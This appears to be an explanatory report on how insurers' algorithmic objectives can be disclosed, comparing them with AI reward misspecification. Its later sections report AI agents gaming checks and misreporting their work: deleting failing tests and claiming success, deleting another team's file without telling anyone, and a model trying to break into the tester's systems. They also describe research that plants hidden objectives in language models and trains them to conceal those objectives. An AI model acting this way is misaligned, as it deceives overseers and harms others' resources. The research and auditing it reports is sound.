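| Policies and procedures | Policies and staff training for nursing facility claims since January 2017, and everything analyzing or discussing nH Predict | Papers on compliance with general medical standards, and policies for other types of facility |
| Development of nH Predict | How it works, its development goals and expected benefits, whether the company designed it to supplant doctors' decisions, and who built it | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
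| Business and finance | Papers on buying naviHealth to handle care after hospital stays, and projected savings on that care | The companies' overall value, revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Papers on government investigations of AI in these claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Staff incentives | Performance evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
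| Oversight | The internal AI review board's work on nH Predict, and its members' names | Nothing |
| People involved | Staff who helped decide to end coverage for 300 members of the proposed class, and everyone who trained staff to use nH Predict | The names of everyone else involved in such decisions |

The refusal to release the source code is a smaller loss to the plaintiffs than the refusal to release the data. If naviHealth did hold staff to the forecast, the evidence is more likely to be in a coordinator's performance evaluation than in the program. Without the data, the plaintiffs can't check for themselves whether the past stays in the database include patients whose insurers stopped paying too early, and will have to rely on the design documents for that.

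UnitedHealth argued that ordinary profit-seeking can't show bad faith. Elkins rejected the request for general profit figures, which she considered irrelevant to the damages, but ordered the company to produce its projected savings on post-hospital care. This distinction is useful in other cases too, because every insurer wants to make a profit, but a savings projection for one kind of care can show what managers expected a particular system to do.

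The company also wanted to exclude anything from before July 2019, when it says it began using nH Predict. Elkins refused, partly because a Senate investigation had found that the company's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and the tool. The tool could have caused that rise, but so could new targets or stricter criteria. Training materials and evaluations from both periods might help tell these explanations apart.

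Getting the documents takes time. The court extended UnitedHealth's deadline from March 30 to April 29 after the company cited the volume and complexity of nearly a decade of records, according to Hilton, in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim*. The documents also go to the plaintiffs, not the public, as ArentFox Schiff points out. Other patients will learn only what appears in later filings or at a trial, and a settlement could keep most of the material from them. A trial would be about the promises in UnitedHealth's insurance documents, so it might never establish what nH Predict was for.

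### A paper the Australian regulator can read but not use

In May 2022, ASIC demanded reports from two IAG subsidiaries on how much their "renewal optimiser" or a customer's propensity to pay affected premiums, and on any consideration of how this affected loyalty discounts. The request covered a technical paper dated June 14, 2020. The companies claimed *legal professional privilege*, the right to keep communications with lawyers confidential, over the paper. They later let ASIC read it under a confidentiality agreement without giving up that claim, and ASIC asked the Federal Court for permission to use the paper as evidence.

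Under Australian law, a confidential document is privileged if its dominant purpose was to obtain legal advice. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Insurance Australia Limited*, ASIC argued that the paper also served to define a pricing problem and to help the compliance team assess it. The judge, Rofe (2026), accepted that IAG's lawyers had needed the facts before they could say whether the company had broken the law, and ruled on February 18 that the paper was privileged.

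IAG had prepared for such a dispute. The paper's main author, an actuary on loan from a consulting firm, attended training on legal privilege and worked in a room that only the project team could enter. The legal team told him not to write anything on a whiteboard that others could see. Every draft carried the words "confidential and privileged".

Privilege protects the paper but not the facts in it, so ASIC can still try to use other records and witnesses to prove how the optimizer worked. The judgment reprints some of that evidence. In a June 2019 email, the head of the pricing team asked colleagues whether their renewal optimization models properly took discounts into account when calculating a "target increase". The email shows that the models had such a target and that a senior manager was unsure whether they handled discounts properly. It doesn't show that any customer lost a discount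 as a result.

The Australian ruling is consistent with the American one. Elkins was deciding which documents were relevant, and US rules limit her order to material that isn't privileged, so UnitedHealth can also withhold its own lawyers' advice. But the two rulings give an insurer that suspects a problem with its objective an uncomfortable incentive to have its lawyers request the fullest explanation of it.

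### When the company investigates itself

Internal investigators can see the label, the threshold, the business measure and the staff targets without a subpoena. In May 2019, the consulting firm Deloitte noticed possible faults in how IAG's discounts worked while helping the company refund one group of customers. IAG's staff investigated and identified three issues, including a limit on how much a premium could change at renewal, which the pricing algorithm applied after the discounts.

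Suppose a customer paid $1,000 last year, has earned a 10 percent discount, and should now pay $900. If the algorithm doesn't let a premium fall by more than 5 percent, the customer pays $950 and loses half the discount. A rule meant to keep prices stable can therefore cancel some or all of a discount applied elsewhere in the same calculation, even if no one intended it to.

IAG reported that problem to ASIC in September 2019, which led to the A$40 million penalty. By June 2022, a taskforce of up to 300 people had refunded about A$179 million on more than 2.1 million policies, and IAG expected the total to reach A$380 million. The other two issues, which concerned renewal pricing, were more complicated and led to the privileged paper. The investigation therefore produced both a public admission and a document that ASIC can't put before a court.

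UnitedHealth has chosen to publish some of its reviews. In November 2026, it released one by FTI Consulting and Rubrum Advising, which it had hired to examine how UnitedHealthcare writes its medical policies. These policies help determine which treatments the insurer covers. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Hemsley, wrote in *A message from our CEO* that the reviewers found rigorous, evidence-based processes and that all nine policies they sampled met their criteria. The reviewers also recommended clearer policies and more formal documentation.

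Pifer Parduhn (2026) pointed out in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* that the review did not examine how UnitedHealthcare applies those policies. A policy might correctly cover nursing care while a patient needs daily therapy. But a reviewer who reads only the policy can't tell how many times a coordinator checks on her, or whether the coordinator's bonus depends on when she leaves.

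An earlier review came closer to this. In December 2025, FTI reported on UnitedHealthcare's management of care services, using 62 audits by outside regulators. According to UnitedHealth Group, the review found that the company's Medicaid and commercial plans fully complied with accreditation benchmarks and that its decisions were clinically grounded. But the lawsuit over nH Predict concerns Medicare plans, and a review of past audits can reveal a target set for staff only if one of those auditors asked about it.

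### What US insurance regulators ask

State insurance departments can demand answers without waiting for a lawsuit. In December 2023, the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI, a template that state departments can issue as guidance, and about half have. It asks insurers to have a written program for governing their AI systems. The July 2023 draft told companies to name the people responsible, document how they monitor and audit their systems, and describe how they detect errors and unfair discrimination in predictive models (*NAIC Releases Highly Anticipated Draft Model Bulletin on Insurers' AI Use*, Insurance Journal, 2023). Under the draft, regulators could also request test records and vendor contracts (*NAIC releases highly-anticipated draft model bulletin on artificial intelligence systems used*, JD Supra).

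Those questions are mostly about process. An insurer could have a responsible executive, a committee and complete test records for a model that predicts the wrong thing.

The September 2026 draft of the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a newer questionnaire, gets closer to the objective. In the first of its four parts, the insurer counts its AI systems in each area of the business, from marketing to claims, and says what they do. The other three cover, in order, governance, details of high-risk models, and those models' data. A regulator can use any part of the questionnaire, alter it, or stop after the first part if the company uses little AI.

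Regulators sharpened several questions in the NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* based on a pilot. According to the summary of changes, the draft now explicitly requests an inventory of models, puts each high-risk model's use and purpose near the top of the form, and asks more about how the insurer developed it. The governance section asks whether a person takes part in decisions that affect customers and whether the insurer cut staff when it introduced the system.

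Asking about a tool's purpose is a good start, but a company can answer with the intended goal. UnitedHealth says that nH Predict helps people plan for a patient's discharge. An insurer could truthfully say the same of a similar tool without mentioning that it judges case managers by how closely they match the tool's forecast. Asking how the insurer developed the model might reveal the label it trained the model to predict. Regulators can adjust the form, so one who wanted to know the staff targets could add a question about them.

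The insurer also partly controls which models get this attention, because it sets its own criteria for high risk. Regulators can ask for the risk assessment behind those criteria and compare it with the inventory. They could then ask, for example, why a company had rated a renewal pricing model as low-risk.

The 12 participating states began the pilot in March 2026 (NAIC, 2026). PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reported that some states built the form into scheduled examinations while others sent it as a separate questionnaire, and that the NAIC planned to consider a final version at its fall meeting. The answers may reveal gaps in the insurers' own knowledge, since nearly a third of health insurers in an NAIC survey did not regularly test their models for bias, according to Bailey's *Insurance AI Under Fire for Alleged Racial Bias*.

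The public won't see the completed forms, because states will treat them as confidential under their examination powers. States do publish some examination reports, but these can focus on outcomes. One from Massachusetts lists how many requests a health insurer approved and denied under *step therapy*, which requires patients to try certain drugs before others. Those counts can't show whether the insurer had a savings target for the program.

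Attorneys general have separate powers to investigate insurers. In October 2026, *Texas attorney general investigates UnitedHealth over care denials* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reported that Texas was investigating whether UnitedHealth had broken laws including the state's law on deceptive trade practices.

### What EU law asks

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a direct answer. It treats AI systems as high-risk if they are used to assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The developer of such a system, which may be the insurer, must write technical documentation covering the system's general logic, main design choices, data and labeling, and "what the system is designed to optimise for". A demand model that helps set health insurance premiums would seem to count as a pricing system. If so, its developer would have to document that it maximizes margin or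 retention.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2, 2027. Under the act, insurers must tell people that they are using a high-risk system to make decisions about them, and someone seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. Insurers must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use such a system. But the developer generally checks its own compliance, and customers don't get the full documentation, which stays with the company unless an authority asks for it.

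The high-risk category is also narrow. It leaves out car and home insurance, and its wording about risk assessment and pricing doesn't obviously cover a program that helps decide when a nursing home stay should end. It is unclear how far the act's definition of AI covers the ordinary regression models that insurers have used for decades, which the NAIC's draft explicitly includes.

EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, addressed part of this gap in an opinion in August 2025. The opinion explains how existing insurance law applies to insurers' AI systems that the act neither bans nor classifies as high-risk, such as those for car insurance pricing and claims. It says insurers should keep records of their data and modeling methods that let a supervisor trace and reproduce the results, with more detail for riskier systems. A supervisor could identify the label from these records, but the opinion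 creates no new legal duties, and records of a model needn't include the targets of the people who use it. A separate EU directive on selling insurance forbids companies to pay or assess staff in ways that conflict with customers' best interests, but doesn't require companies to publish those targets.

The table compares what an insurer must state under the main compulsory routes. Researchers, insiders and internal reviews can uncover any of these items, but these sources don't normally carry a duty to disclose.

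| Route | Label | Decision threshold | Business measure | Staff targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rate filing | Usually clear from the claims data | Rating rules, but often not underwriting guidelines | Only if the regulator asks | No |
| NAIC questionnaire | May emerge from how the insurer developed the model | If the regulator asks | May emerge from the model's purpose | If the regulator asks |
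| Order in the UnitedHealth case | Design documents, but not the data | Policies and training, but not the model's rules | Development goals and projected savings | Yes |
| EU AI Act, life and health pricing | Yes, in the documentation | To the extent that it is a main design choice | Yes, if the system optimizes it | No |

### The case for secrecy

Insurers have three main reasons to resist disclosure. One is that a model can be a trade secret. An insurer that has spent years collecting data and finding out which details predict claims would lose its advantage if a rival could copy the result from a public file. This is a good argument for protecting data, source code and the weight of each factor, but a weaker one for protecting the objective. If an insurer maximizes expected margin subject to a minimum renewal rate, a rival could have guessed most of that, although the exact rate might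 be useful to it.

The second reason is gaming, which is mostly a problem for thresholds. If a car insurer announced that it pays repair bills under $2,000 without inspecting the car, a dishonest garage could charge $1,950 for a $1,400 repair. Life insurance applicants who know which answers trigger a blood test could similarly change their answers to avoid one. But a patient who knows that a model predicts days in a nursing home, or that a case manager has to match its forecast, can do little except appeal. And if customers learned that they were paying more because they seldom threaten to leave, they might start getting other quotes. The insurer would lose money, but its estimate of their risk would be as good as before.

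If insurers disclose how their systems work only to the regulator, that deals with gaming and most of the trade-secret problem. But everyone else then has to trust the regulator to read what it receives, and New Mexico approved an Allstate filing without reviewing it.

The third objection is that disclosure takes too much work. Trade groups have heavily criticized the NAIC's questionnaire, Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. In comments the NAIC collected on an earlier draft, one group asked it to drop the entire part about data because filling it in by hand would be too burdensome. UnitedHealth told Elkins that naming everyone involved in ending coverage would mean identifying thousands of current and former employees, so she limited the request to staff who handled the cases of 300 members.

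Stating an objective should take much less work than listing every data field or employee, as long as the company knows its objective. IAG apparently had to find out how parts of its own renewal pricing worked. Its actuary was circulating a draft of the technical paper by November 2019, consulted several pricing teams, and finished it in June 2020. The draft was so technical that IAG brought in a second consultant to write a plainer summary before the paper was finished.

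## How far does the insurance evidence carry over to other AI systems?

IAG had to investigate its own renewal pricing, but its staff could find out what the software did because people had written the rules and chosen what the demand model predicted. This can be harder for the developers of a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text, because they choose how to train it but nobody writes the rules it ends up following.

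Many language models are trained partly with *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task, a scoring program gives the attempt a number called a reward, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The reward serves the same purpose as the label and objective function in an insurance model. But training compares a cost model's predictions with existing bills, whereas an AI agent, a model that can run commands and edit files, affects its score through its actions.

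*Reward misspecification* means that the reward omits or distorts part of what the developers wanted. Suppose a coding agent earns one point whenever a program passes all its tests. Repairing the program earns the point in 60 percent of attempts, and deleting the failing test earns it every time, so training favors deletion.

A *learned hidden objective* is an aim that a trained system pursues although its developers did not specify it. A system can learn one even when the reward is correct. If every good repair in training also pleased a reviewer, the agent might have learned either to repair programs or to please reviewers, and its scores would be the same in both cases. The difference would show only when a reviewer liked a bad repair. In insurance, by contrast, somebody at the company usually knows about a hidden optimization target and doesn't disclose it.

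### Sorting the insurance cases

| Insurance mechanism | Closest category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spending as the label for health need | Reward misspecification | Spending omits needs that nobody treated |
| Past underwriting decisions as the label for mortality risk | Reward misspecification | The label contains errors the underwriters shared |
| Premiums that depend on a forecast of who will renew | Organizational choice | The company decided to maximize margin or retention |
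| Review thresholds and staff targets | Organizational choice | Managers set them outside the model |
| An accurate cost model that picks up race from addresses | Neither | The label is right, and the dispute is about which information to allow |
| No claims data on refused applicants | Neither | The records are incomplete whatever the label |

*An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) models society's welfare separately from the algorithm designer's private objective. A renewal model can serve its designer's objective perfectly and still leave customers worse off, and more accurate data would only help it do so.

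None of these cases shows a model with aims of its own. When Obermeyer's team changed the label but kept the inputs and training method, the ranking of patients changed too, as one would expect of software that fits whatever label it is given. The other mechanisms also have ordinary explanations, such as a formula, a setting or an instruction to staff. Insurance models also have little opportunity to pursue an aim, because they only return a price, a class or a number of days. Behavior that persists across different situations and that the label can't explain would be evidence of a learned aim.

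An insurance company may be the closest match to an agent trained by reward. When a private Medicare plan records more diagnoses to raise its payments, the plan is in the agent's position and Medicare is in the developer's.

### Predicting one thing while hoping for another

Mullainathan and Obermeyer, who worked on the cost-label study, have also written about the problem with labels more generally. *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017) points out that health data measure both inputs and outcomes imperfectly, so a model can reproduce or even magnify existing errors. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (2021) argues that racial bias from a faulty label differs from other kinds and is harder to detect. One reason is that the usual checks compare predictions with the same label. The hospital's algorithm passed such a check. Similarly, a coding agent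 that deleted a test would pass the tests that remain.

Replacing the label can work, as the 84 percent fall in the developer's own data showed. But in *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) doubt that technical repairs are enough. They define *predictive optimization* as using machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and then making decisions about them based on those predictions. They collected 47 possible examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages and examined eight closely.

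Wang and colleagues raise seven objections to systems that make decisions about people by predicting what will happen to them or what they will do. Good predictions may not lead to good decisions, the target may not match the goal, and the training data may not resemble the people the system is used on. Social outcomes are hard to predict, performance differs between groups, and people can't easily contest a decision. People may also change their behavior to get a better score. Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to justify them before deployment.

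Wang and colleagues' definition of predictive optimization covers cost-based pricing and forecasts of nursing home stays. It leaves out models that copy underwriters, which they call automating judgment, and Cigna's list of acceptable diagnoses, which automates a rule. Two of their eight cases come from insurance: ImpactPro, the care-management algorithm that Obermeyer's team studied, and Velogica, a life underwriting tool from the reinsurer SCOR. They give Velogica's target as death or *lapse*, meaning that the customer stops paying. A life insurer can profit when a policy lapses, so a model that predicts lapse may serve the company without measuring anyone's risk of dying.

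The paper reports concrete evidence of a mismatched target and unrepresentative data for ImpactPro. For Velogica, it has only partial or circumstantial evidence on all seven points, partly because SCOR had published no details of the tool's accuracy. The lack of published details is a good reason to demand them, but it doesn't show that Velogica's predictions are poor.

Kleinberg and colleagues defend prediction by arguing that some decisions need only a forecast. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain, so a person deciding whether to take one needs to know only how likely rain is. Wang and colleagues say they found no real case like this, but setting a car insurer's pure premium comes fairly close. The premium has to cover expected claims, and charging it probably has little effect on whether the driver crashes. Stopping payment for a patient's nursing care is different because the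 decision can change how well the patient recovers.

Johnson and Zhang give the other reply, that the alternatives are worse than they look. Officials who write eligibility rules by hand often leave the goal vague, rely on crude categories and never test whether the rules work, while a predictive model at least has an explicit target. Wang and colleagues answer that officials could test their rules too, and that simple formulas often predict about as well as machine learning.

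They also suggest partial lotteries among people who meet a minimum standard. A hospital could fill the last places in a care program this way, then compare the people who got places with those who didn't to see who benefits. An insurer can't set premiums by lottery and still match price to risk. Wang and colleagues accept that the stakes and people's degree of choice also matter. A driver who dislikes a quote can usually ask another company, but a nursing home patient can't switch plans on day 17 of a stay.

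Later work has made this less of an all-or-nothing dispute. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) finds that improving a model isn't always more important than screening more people. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes a simple model by Shirali and colleagues in which picking individuals beats helping whole units only if the budget is high and the units are fairly equal. If a few clinics had most of the sick patients, for example, sending nurses to those clinics might do more good than scoring everyone.

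### Errors in the measure and responses to it

Goodhart's law is often used to describe any bad proxy, which hides the difference between a faulty measurement and people reacting to it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimizing a measure can weaken its link to the goal. The examples in the last column apply their categories to insurance:

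| Effect | What weakens the link | Insurance example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses favorable errors | Patients picked after an expensive six months, whose bills then fell |
| Extremal | The measure reaches values where the old relationship fails | A hypothetical renewal model that learned from 5 percent increases and is used to set 20 percent ones |
| Causal | The decision-maker changes the measure without changing the goal | Nursing home stays that get shorter because the insurer stops paying |
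| Adversarial | Someone with different goals responds to the measure | Medicare plans that search old charts for more diagnoses |

The regressional effect needs nothing more than random error. If measured need is true need plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves, then

expected need = average + (score − average) × V_need / (V_need + V_error)

where V is the variance. Suppose the average is 50 and the two variances are equal. A patient who scores 90 has an expected need of 70, and one who scores 80 has an expected need of 65. The scores exaggerate both needs but still put the patients in the right order. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest kind to beat, since a statistician can correct for the expected error. Manheim and Garrabrant add that no inexact measure avoids it.

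The cost label's errors were worse because they were systematic and put patients in the wrong order. They also existed before any hospital used the scores, so they don't fit the paper's strict definition of a Goodhart effect, in which optimization causes the breakdown. The closest category is a measure that also depends on something its user has ignored, in this case access to care.

The remedies also differ in how long they last. A hospital that replaces a bad label can expect the improvement to last if nobody is trying to influence the new label. When Medicare drops the diagnoses that insurers inflate most, insurers can look for others to inflate.

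An AI agent that deletes a failing test is hard to place in this scheme, because the deletion looks the same whether the effect is causal or adversarial. The effect is causal if the agent is just part of the developer's optimization, since the process has changed the measure without improving the program, and adversarial if the agent has goals of its own.

The harm from a flawed measure also depends on how hard the system searches. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends critically on the *tail* of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. In the weak form of the law, pushing the measure further stops helping the goal, while in the strong form it harms the goal. An insurer choosing between two renewal prices is unlikely to find a rare, enormous gap, but an agent that can try thousands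 of command sequences is much more likely to find one.

### How often AI agents cheat

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines *reward hacking* as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. In December 2026, the safety-testing company Gray Swan began publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares the share of runs in which agents cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported a high of 62.8 percent, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using and didn't report it.

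The spread suggests that developers can do a lot about cheating, as does *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute. Every model the institute checked attempted to cheat in its cybersecurity tests, but more capable models did not do so consistently more or less often. The institute attributes the differences between models largely to training methods.

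Rates of cheating may be lower in ordinary use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organization Transluce, Zhang (2026) found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2 percent of sessions. In one, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then declared the set of tests converted. The figure isn't directly comparable with Gray Swan's, which comes from scenarios built for testing and counts other kinds of cheating.

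Cheating can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled rejected. On a new problem with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70 percent among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent among those that had seen an empty record.

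These results are stronger evidence of gaming than anything in the insurance models, because the software takes the improper step itself. But they don't establish that the software learned a hidden objective. An agent might cheat because training rewarded it, because the instructions seemed to allow it, or because it was imitating a teammate. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying deceptive intent. When it asked models about their behavior, they often described prohibited actions as allowed, possibly because they misunderstood the rules.

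The route to harm also differs. Frances Walter lost her nursing care because an insurer stopped paying, and people at several points could have decided otherwise. In one AISI test that was impossible to solve because of a mistake, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's systems. Nobody had to approve the attempt, which triggered a security alert but did no damage.

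Failures are hard to count both in insurance and in other AI systems. The number of denials reversed on appeal is a poor measure of how many were wrong, and Efroni notes that human inspection and AI judges, the usual ways of detecting reward hacking, can both be unreliable. Efroni's solution is to plant detectable shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can automatically record whether an agent used one. A regulator could similarly submit invented claims whose correct outcomes are already known.

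### Auditing a model with a planted objective

In a 2025 experiment, which *Diff Mining* (2026) describes, Samuel Marks and colleagues planted a hidden objective in a language model to test whether auditors could find it. They trained the model to hold 52 false beliefs about which answers reward models score highly. Reward models are programs that score a language model's answers during training. One false belief was that they give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. A model acting on this belief would add chocolate to raise its score, whether or not the user wanted any. The researchers then trained the model to hide these beliefs.

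*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that the auditors did not know the objective and that the study examined eight auditing techniques.

*Diff Mining* later recovered some of the beliefs by looking for words that the extra training had made more likely. On Spanish text, the method found color words, which matched a planted belief that reward models prefer Spanish answers that mention a color. "AI" was also among the top results, which hinted at what all 52 beliefs had in common.

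In a larger follow-up, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. They used two methods to implant each behavior and two to train the model not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model, and the audit succeeded if any of the investigator's ten guesses about the hidden behavior was right.

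The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of audits with ordinary chat access and 58.0 percent with the best tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many passages of plain text, outside the usual chat format, for the audited model to continue. With it, the investigator succeeded in more than 80 percent of audits of models that had learned the implanted behavior from documents describing it. The gains were modest for models that had learned from example conversations, and largely disappeared when those models also had the stronger training against confessing.

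Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that examine a model's internal activity were less useful than the best prompting tools. A tool could also produce relevant evidence without improving the investigation, because the investigator used the tool too little or couldn't separate the evidence from noise.

Auditors of insurers usually see internal documents rather than the model itself. The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth, for example, will get internal documents but not the source code or the data. Such documents are the right place to look for a target set for staff, since examining the model would reveal nothing about it. But they could be useless for finding a hidden objective that the model learned, because managers might describe their own goals honestly and completely without knowing what the model had learned.

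An insurer's records can also confirm that a target existed, which these audits can't do. For example, an email might show that managers chose a retention target. In the AI experiments, the researchers could check guesses against the behaviors they had planted. Nobody has a comparable list for a model already in use, so an auditor would have to test all ten guesses, and all of them might be wrong.
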